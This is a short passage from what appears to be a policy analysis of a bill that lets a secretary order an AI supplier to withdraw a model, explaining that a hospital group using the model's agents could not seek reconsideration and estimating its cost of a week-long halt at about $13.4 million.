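The bill gives these rights only to the company that received the order. If the secretary wrongly ordered the supplier to withdraw a sound model, the hospital group could not ask for reconsideration, although it would bear much of the cost. Halting the agents would cost $20,000 an hour at each of its four hospitals, so a mistake that took a week to correct would cost the group about $13.4 million. The group's best protection would be its backup for the agents' work, which it could start using without waiting for the secretary or a court.
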